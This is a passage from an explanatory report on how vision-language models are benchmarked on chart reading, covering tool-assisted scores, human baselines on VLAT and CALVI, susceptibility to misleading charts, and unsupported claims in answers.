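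Such differences are much too small to explain a rise of nearly 30 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists better vision among the improvements, which may explain most of the rise. But once a benchmark is popular, developers also have a reason to train on the kinds of charts it contains. That training would usefully improve how models read wind roses and survival curves, but it might not help them read a specialist chart the benchmark left out.

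The models may also have been trained on the answers. Surge published all 100 images, questions and answers at launch, though it held back the experts' worked solutions. Similar scores from three developers' models don't rule this out, because all three developers could have collected the same files.

There is good reason to doubt that leaks contributed much to Fable 5.1's results, because it scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them. If it had memorized the answers, it could have given them without tools. No such comparison is available for the 73.4%, and either better vision or memorized answers would produce a high score without tools. The cleanest test would be for Surge to commission another hundred tasks under the same rules and keep them private.

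### What tools add

Without tools, a model has to answer from the image as its encoder delivers it. With tools, it can work on the picture. For its tests, Anthropic gave each model a tool for cropping the image and a container, a sealed-off computer where it could run code on the image file. Scores on Chartography rose by 44 to 58 points, according to the system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1:

| Model | Without tools, % | With tools, % |
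|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 |

Code can help a model find the value of Corley's unlabelled grey bar in the bicycle chart. It can search the image for the pixel rows that contain the top of the bar and the gridlines. If the line for 0 is at row 500 and the line for 60 is at row 200, each percentage point takes up five rows. A bar whose top is at row 400 is 100 rows tall, so its value is 20%. The model still has to recognize which bar belongs to Corley in 2010 and what the axis measures, but it no longer has to estimate the bar's height visually.

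These results support the view that weak perception held the models back in July. Opus 4.8 went from 17% to 75% with a crop tool and some standard software, which don't show a model which curve an engineer would follow. It must therefore have had most of the professional knowledge it needed but lacked accurate readings to apply it to. Part of the gain may also come from working in steps, which gives a model more chances to notice a mistake. Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored much higher with tools than with reasoning alone at the same cost or less, so extra computation alone can't explain the gain.

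With tools, the older Opus 4.8 also scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 did without them four months later. How well a model reads charts therefore depends partly on the software around it. A person who pastes a chart into an assistant that can run code may get far better answers than the no-tools scores suggest, but may not if their program sends the same model only the image.

Models with tools still get some images wrong. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models code and image-inspection tools and tested them on 161 tasks about scientific images, a category broader than charts. Each model tried every task three times. The leader in November, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks, or 64%. Using the tools more didn't reliably improve answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher, 60% compared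 with 59%.

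## Human chart reading and what the questions leave out

The fifth premise is that the questions cover what reading and interpreting a chart involves. If they cover only a small part of it, a model could score 100% on a benchmark and still read charts poorly. Researchers measured how well people read charts for years before they tested models, and their tests provide an outside standard for judging ChartQA's questions.

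### What chart literacy covers

Visualisation researchers call this ability chart literacy, graph literacy or visualisation literacy. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, describe a 2011 test called GGR that divides it into three levels. For the bicycle chart, the levels might look like this:

- Reading the data means finding a value, such as Corley's 44% in 2020.
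- Reading between the data means comparing or combining values, for example to find that Corley's share rose by 24 points.
- Reading beyond the data means drawing a conclusion that no mark shows, such as whether cycling is catching on in the region.

A careful reader also notices when a chart's design gives a false impression. Suppose the newspaper starts the vertical axis at 28 instead of 0. Aldby's bar for 2020 is then twelve times as tall as Brant's, although Aldby's 52% is less than twice Brant's 30%. Someone who reads the two data labels gets both values right but may still misjudge the difference.

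Researchers don't agree on exactly which skills chart literacy includes. Verma and colleagues observe that benchmarks for models often have realistic charts but fairly simple questions, while tests for people have fewer questions that cover a wider range of skills. ChartQA fits their description of model benchmarks, since nearly all of its questions belong to the first two levels.

### VLAT and CALVI, two tests written for people

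The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 charts, each of a different type. The types include bar, line and pie charts, a scatterplot, a histogram, a map and a treemap, which divides a rectangle into smaller ones whose areas represent values. The tasks include retrieving a value, judging a trend, spotting an anomaly and finding clusters of points.

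Sixteen of the questions are true-or-false, three have three options and 34 have four, so someone who guessed every time would get about 17.5 right, or 33%. Test-takers can skip a question, and a corrected score removes the benefit of guessing:

corrected score = *R* − *W* / (*C* − 1),

where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *C* the number of options. On four-option questions, a guesser gets three wrong for every one right, which makes the corrected score zero. The 191 people in the original study averaged 34.7 right answers, or 65.5%, as Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, report.

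The Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations (CALVI) tests whether people can cope with misleading charts. It has 45 questions about charts with a misleading feature, such as an unsuitable scale, and 15 about ordinary charts. One possible answer is that the chart doesn't allow a conclusion. The 497 people in the original study each answered all 15 questions about ordinary charts and a random 15 of those about misleading charts. They got 80% of the ordinary-chart questions right but only 39% of the misleading-chart questions, which means many people who can read an ordinary chart are still misled by a bad one.

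### The same questions for people and models

Verma and colleagues combined GGR, VLAT and CALVI with three other tests in a collection called CHART-6. Two of these, HOLF and HOLF-Multi, come from psychology experiments and use computer-generated charts of eight real datasets. The third is a random sample of 125 ChartQA test questions with numerical answers, with roughly the same mix of chart types, publishers and question styles as ChartQA.

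Earlier studies had collected people's answers to five of the tests. For the ChartQA sample, Verma and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person answered 25 questions, and each question got ten answers. The same 5% margin of error applied to people's and models' answers.

The eight models were GPT-4V, three versions of LLaVA, two of BLIP-2, Pix2Struct and MatCha. All date from early 2024 or before, so their scores don't describe current models. Each model answered all 851 questions ten times. Replies had to be in a usable form, such as a single number or one of the listed options, and many were not. LLaVA-1.6 gave a usable reply in 32% of attempts and MatCha in 83%. Verma and colleagues therefore scored the models twice, once ignoring unusable replies and once counting them as wrong.

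GPT-4V was the strongest model overall. The table shows how far it fell below the human average, in percentage points:

| Test | Questions | People | Gap, usable replies only | Gap, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | 13 | 1,135 | 56 | 58 |
| VLAT | 53 | 1,135 | 12 | 12 |
| CALVI | 60 | 497 | Not given | 37 |
| HOLF | 384 | 531 | 15 | 37 |
| HOLF-Multi | 216 | 1,743 | 7 | 14 |
| ChartQA sample | 125 | 50 | 6 | 26 |

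(The 37 for HOLF may be a copying error, since the paper prints the same gap and the same margin of error for CALVI.)

Much of the apparent gap between people and models on ChartQA depended on how the researchers treated badly formatted answers. GPT-4V was six points behind people when only usable replies counted, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and 26 points behind when unusable replies counted as errors. The first figure is generous because the model could in effect skip questions, while the second includes errors of wording as well as misreadings.

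The gap on GGR was far larger, though GGR has only 13 questions, so the margin of error is more than 20 points either way. A researcher who had tested GPT-4V only on ChartQA would have had little reason to expect such a poor result.

#### Different mistakes

Verma and colleagues also asked whether the questions people found hard were hard for models too. For each question, they calculated the share of people who got it right and the share of a model's attempts that were right, then measured the correlation between the two across all the questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same questions were easy or hard for both people and the model, and 0 would mean no connection.

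People's results vary by chance, so even a perfect imitation of human readers wouldn't reach exactly 1. To find a realistic maximum, the researchers split the people into random halves and compared the two. On the ChartQA sample, this maximum was 0.89, and GPT-4V, the closest model, reached 0.43. On the other tests, the closest models reached 0.21 to 0.63, and the maximums were 0.89 to 1.00.

The resemblance between GPT-4V and people was stronger for broad categories. Types of task that were easier for people, such as finding a value, were usually easier for GPT-4V too. But GPT-4V did better than people on a few chart types, including pie charts with numerical answers and bubble charts with multiple-choice answers, and much worse on stacked bar charts.

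A VLAT score is weaker evidence about a model's other chart-reading abilities than about a person's, even if both score 90%. People's chart-reading skills tend to develop together, so someone with a high score can probably also read a chart that VLAT leaves out. A model may be good at one of these skills and bad at another, which is rarely true of people. GPT-4o, for instance, did better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ChartMuseum but far worse at estimating unlabelled values.

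Newer models may make mistakes that are more like people's, or so few mistakes that there is little to compare. Verma and colleagues say Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 solve many complex chart tasks, but they didn't test either one.

### VLAT and CALVI scores from 2025 to 2026

In an early study by Bendeck and Stasko, GPT-4's VLAT score was at the 16th percentile of human scores, meaning that about five in six people did better. Pandey and Ottley tested four later models, giving each model both tests ten times with the questions and options in random order. These are the average scores in per cent:

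| | VLAT | CALVI, misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.5 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.8 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 43.8 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.5 | 30.0 |

Claude did best on the ordinary charts and worst on the misleading ones, while Gemini did the opposite. Gemini's VLAT score is low partly because it skipped about 12 of the 53 questions, as the prompt told models to do when they were unsure. Gemini was right on 55% of the questions it answered, compared with 54% for GPT-4o.

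The CALVI results varied greatly depending on how the chart misled readers. On charts that show totals where the reader needs rates, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini answered every question correctly, while people scored about 10%. But all four models got every question about missing data wrong. On charts with a scale running in an unusual direction, people scored about 50% and the models 8 to 18%. Models could therefore do better than people on some problems with what a chart leaves out, but they did poorly when they had to check how the axis worked.

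Later models score much higher on VLAT. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) created new questions and charts of the same 12 types, so that the models couldn't rely on answers they had seen before. Each model answered every question 120 times with the options in different orders. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.7%, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. GPT-5.2 was right every time on the line-chart question that asks for the highest or lowest value, while GPT-4 had been right in only 2% of trials in an earlier study with a similar test.

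All three models scored above the 65.5% human average, but the comparison isn't exact. The people took the original VLAT, which used different data, and could skip questions, whereas the models were prompted to guess if unsure. Guessing can't account for most of the other two models' leads of 26 and 28 points, though it could explain more of Claude's 14-point lead.

Despite a high average score, Claude never gave the right value for a part of a stacked bar in 120 attempts, and it gave the right range for a bar chart only 5% of the time. When the researchers added an example question with its own chart to the prompt, Claude's score fell to 57.3%, while Gemini's and GPT-5.2's rose slightly. On one line-chart question, Claude went from always right to always wrong, possibly because it was reading the example chart instead of the one in the question.

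Seto and colleagues then tested whether the same models could spot misleading features. They used Misleading ChartQA, a collection of about 3,000 misleading charts, and added corrected versions of some of them to see whether models would find faults that weren't there. The prompt listed the possible faults with definitions and asked for all that applied. All three models did poorly. Claude did best, although it had been the weakest on VLAT. In both studies, the models' ranking on ordinary charts poorly predicted their ranking on misleading ones.

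### What "above human" means

Developers and journalists often compare a model's score with a human baseline, the score that people got on the same benchmark. On VLAT, the baseline is the average score for members of the public. The baselines on the newer chart benchmarks come from other groups of people and are calculated differently.

For ChartQAPro, Masry and colleagues had one graduate student from their own group answer 50 random questions of each of the five types. The student's scores ranged from 70.4% on hypothetical questions to 94.0% on multiple choice. The published baseline of 85.02% is the plain average of the five scores, but the models' overall scores give more weight to types with more questions. Weighted the same way, the student's score would be 83.9%. The difference is small, but the student's 80% on factoid questions, which make up more than half of the benchmark, has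 a margin of error of 11 points either way. A model that scored 86% would have outscored one expert on a sample of questions, which is weak evidence that it is better than people.

Tang and colleagues measured human performance on ChartMuseum with six of the 13 computer scientists who had written its questions, so the participants knew from experience what kind of question to expect. They worked in two groups of three, and each group answered 50 questions that other people had written. The 93.0% human baseline is the score of the groups' majority answers. Individually, the six scored 76%, 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 96%, an average of 90.7%. A majority vote removes many slips that one person makes alone, so a fair comparison would let a model answer three times and take the majority answer as well. The best model of July 2026 scored 86%, below the baseline and five of the individuals but above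 the sixth.

Wang and colleagues report a human score of 80.5% on CharXiv's reasoning questions. The top score on Mercor's leaderboard, 95.3%, probably also covers the easier descriptive questions, so that model's reasoning score could be as low as 76.5%, four points below the human score.

"Human" means an average member of the public for VLAT, one specialist for ChartQAPro and a panel of specialists for ChartMuseum. None of these baselines measures how well people read charts they need for their own work. A human score below 100% also does not always mean that people misread the charts, since some of the lost points may be due to unclear questions or errors in the answer key.

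### Misleading charts

ChartQA doesn't test whether models can read misleading charts correctly. In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) used data from ChartQA to build such a test, called VisDeception. It has 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one has a single misleading feature. The test covers eight kinds of feature, with 100 pairs for each. For example, an inverted axis makes an increase look like a decrease, and a truncated axis exaggerates differences between bars.

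Each pair has one question and seven ordered answers. For a line chart, the answers run from "strong decrease" (1) to "strong increase" (7). A program computed the correct answer from the data, and the prompt gave no hint that a chart might be misleading.

A model may also misread the honest chart, so the researchers measured how much further from the truth the misleading version took it. If *G* is the correct answer, *O* the model's answer for the honest chart and *M* its answer for the misleading one, the effect for that pair is

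|*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*|.

The Deception Score is the average over all pairs. Suppose a line shows a moderate increase, which is answer 6. A model that gives 6 for the honest chart and 2, a moderate decrease, for the inverted one adds 4 points for that pair. These are the results for six of the ten models:

| Model | Inverted axis | Truncated axis | All eight features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
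| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 1.97 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.11 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.09 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

An inverted axis misled most of the models far more than any other feature. A model would score 2 if it reversed a moderate trend in half of the charts and read the others correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly avoided the mistake, so the weakness isn't inherent to vision-language models. Larger models didn't necessarily do better, since Qwen3-VL-32B did about as badly as the version a quarter of its size.

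The truncated axis had a much smaller effect. The models may have used the numbers on the axis to work out the bars' values instead of comparing their heights. Relying on printed numbers, which lets a model answer many ChartQA questions without judging the marks, can therefore help on a misleading chart.

VisDeception didn't test people, so its scores can't show whether models are easier to mislead than people are. The models it tested are also no longer current. Still, because the paired charts differ only in design, it is hard to blame the errors on unfamiliar data or difficult questions.

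Mahbub and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a model first wrote out the chart's data, axes and other properties in a structured form, then answered the question using both the image and this description. This roughly halved GPT-4o's overall Deception Score, from 0.50 to 0.26, and cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.10 to 0.02. Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse. In one case, it wrote in its description that the axis was inverted but still answered as if the line were falling. Identifying a misleading design and correcting for it are evidently separate skills, so a test of one doesn't measure the other.

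### Correct answers with unsupported explanations

Assistants usually answer questions about charts in sentences, not just numbers. A model might answer that Corley's share rose by 24 points "as new cycle lanes opened". A scoring program that checks only the number would mark this answer correct, although the chart doesn't mention cycle lanes.

In *Beyond Answer Correctness*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Dahiya and Saini examined one model's responses to 200 ChartQAPro questions and found that 87.1% of the responses with correct answers contained at least one claim the chart didn't support. After they trained the model first on charts and then to base its claims on the evidence, the share fell to 35.7%.

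The 87.1% doesn't mean that most of what the model wrote was unsupported. The share of flawed responses depends on how many claims each one makes. If every response had ten claims and each claim had an 18.5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the share of responses with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.185)¹⁰ ≈ 0.871.

By the same calculation, about 4% of claims would be unsupported after the training. A model could also lower its rate by writing less, but this would help a reader only if the model left out the unsupported claims and kept the useful ones.

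Another reason for caution is that Dahiya and Saini describe the model's answers before this training as nearly all correct, whereas the best model of July 2026 scored 72% on the whole of ChartQAPro. The 200 questions may have been unusually easy for the model, or the scoring may have been more lenient. The rate might be quite different for other models and charts, but the result shows that nearly all of a model's answers can be correct while most of its explanations contain something the chart doesn't show.

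### Doubting the chart

Readers sometimes have good reason to think that a chart is wrong. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bubble chart of the planets with the sizes of Mars and Jupiter swapped, paired with the question of which planet has the larger diameter. A model that answers "Mars" has followed the chart, while one that answers "Jupiter" has either used its own knowledge or misread the bubbles.

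Lee and colleagues wrote a version of VLAT with many conflicts between the charts and known facts, and gave it to 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most models tended to follow the chart, but a minority relied more on prior knowledge. The 30 people who took the same test overwhelmingly followed the chart. Instructions to trust either the chart or known facts changed the behaviour of some models much more than others, and models that read charts well weren't necessarily easier to steer.

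These results also affect how we interpret ordinary VLAT scores. Several of the 15 models reached the human level on the original test, but its charts use real data, so the models may have answered some questions from memory. Replacing the data with random values removes that help, but a model that reads the new chart correctly and then answers from memory is marked wrong, so its score understates how well it can read charts.

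"Mars" is the right answer on a test of reading, but the most useful reply to someone who wants to know about planets would be that the chart shows Mars as larger and must be wrong. A short-answer test with one stored answer gives no credit for that extra information and might mark the reply wrong.

Doubts about a source are usually less clear-cut. A reader of the bicycle chart might ask who counted the bicycles, how many households they surveyed and whether they used the same method in both years. The reader can't answer these questions from the image alone. ChartQAPro's unanswerable questions test whether a model detects that a fact is missing, but not whether it requests one when the question seems answerable.

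### Interactive charts and analysts' questions

People using an interactive chart or dashboard must choose a view that answers their question and notice when a filter has removed something important. ChartQA and ChartQAPro don't test either skill because they give the model one fixed view. Masry and colleagues plan to add interactive charts and dashboards.

Hutchinson, Jianu and colleagues (2025), in *Chart Question Answering from Real-World Analytical Narratives*, built a dataset that comes closer to how analysts use charts. They started from 22 notebooks, documents that combine text, code and charts. University students wrote the notebooks for a data visualisation course, choosing their own data and research questions. The students weren't professional analysts, but they made each chart to find something out and explained their findings in the text.

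A language model turned passages of this text into 429 multiple-choice questions, without access to the charts. A visualisation expert checked the questions and kept 205, which refer to 103 images. More than a third of the questions involve several charts or several views of one chart. For charts with menus or buttons, the researchers saved a picture of every option. Every question includes "cannot be determined" as a possible answer, and it is correct for 33. GPT-4.1 scored 69.3% on the dataset, while random guessing among the five options would give 20%.

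The dataset partly addresses the complaint that chart questions are artificial, because its questions come from what someone wanted to learn from the data. Comparing it with ChartQA doesn't show that such questions are harder for models, because the charts and answer format also differ. The dataset also doesn't fully test the use of interactive charts, since the model is given pictures of the relevant views and doesn't have to find them. Some values that appeared only when a reader pointed at a mark are missing from the pictures, so the correct answer to a question about them is that it can't be determined.

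The notebooks also provide some support for simpler benchmarks. Of the 205 questions, 123 ask for a single value or for a highest or lowest value. Even students exploring data they had chosen often wrote about individual figures, so ChartQA's many lookups aren't as remote from real analysis as they may seem. However, the share of such questions could partly reflect which sentences were easiest for the language model to turn into questions with one clear answer.

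### The case for short answers

Tang and colleagues left "why" and "how" questions out of ChartMuseum because the answers tend to be long and partly a matter of opinion. Two experts could defensibly disagree about whether the bicycle chart shows that cycling is catching on. If a model's answer matched one expert's view, a benchmark would need a rule for deciding whether that answer was an error. With short answers, other researchers can repeat the test and check individual results. Grading is also cheap, at about $0.20 for a language model to judge one model's answers to all of ChartMuseum's test questions.

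Tang and colleagues also argue that researchers can turn many broader tasks into short questions. CALVI and VisDeception do this for misleading charts. A test could ask which of four conclusions the bicycle chart supports, or which missing fact would matter most for judging the trend. ChartQA could have tested these skills with short answers, but its creators asked for other kinds of questions.

Multiple-choice questions make interpretation easier because someone has already thought of the possible conclusions. A model that picks the right one from a list might not have come up with it alone, just as a reader may overlook a truncated axis until asked about it. To test whether models can reach conclusions unaided, researchers would have to give them a chart with an open request, such as "What should I take from this?", and have several people judge the replies for accuracy, relevance and missing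 warnings. The judges would sometimes disagree, which would limit how precisely the test could rank models.

Short questions are better at detecting poor chart reading than at confirming good interpretation. A model that misreads Corley's bars can't be relied on to explain the region's cycling, however fluent its explanation. But a model that reads every value correctly may still draw a conclusion that three towns and two years of data can't support.
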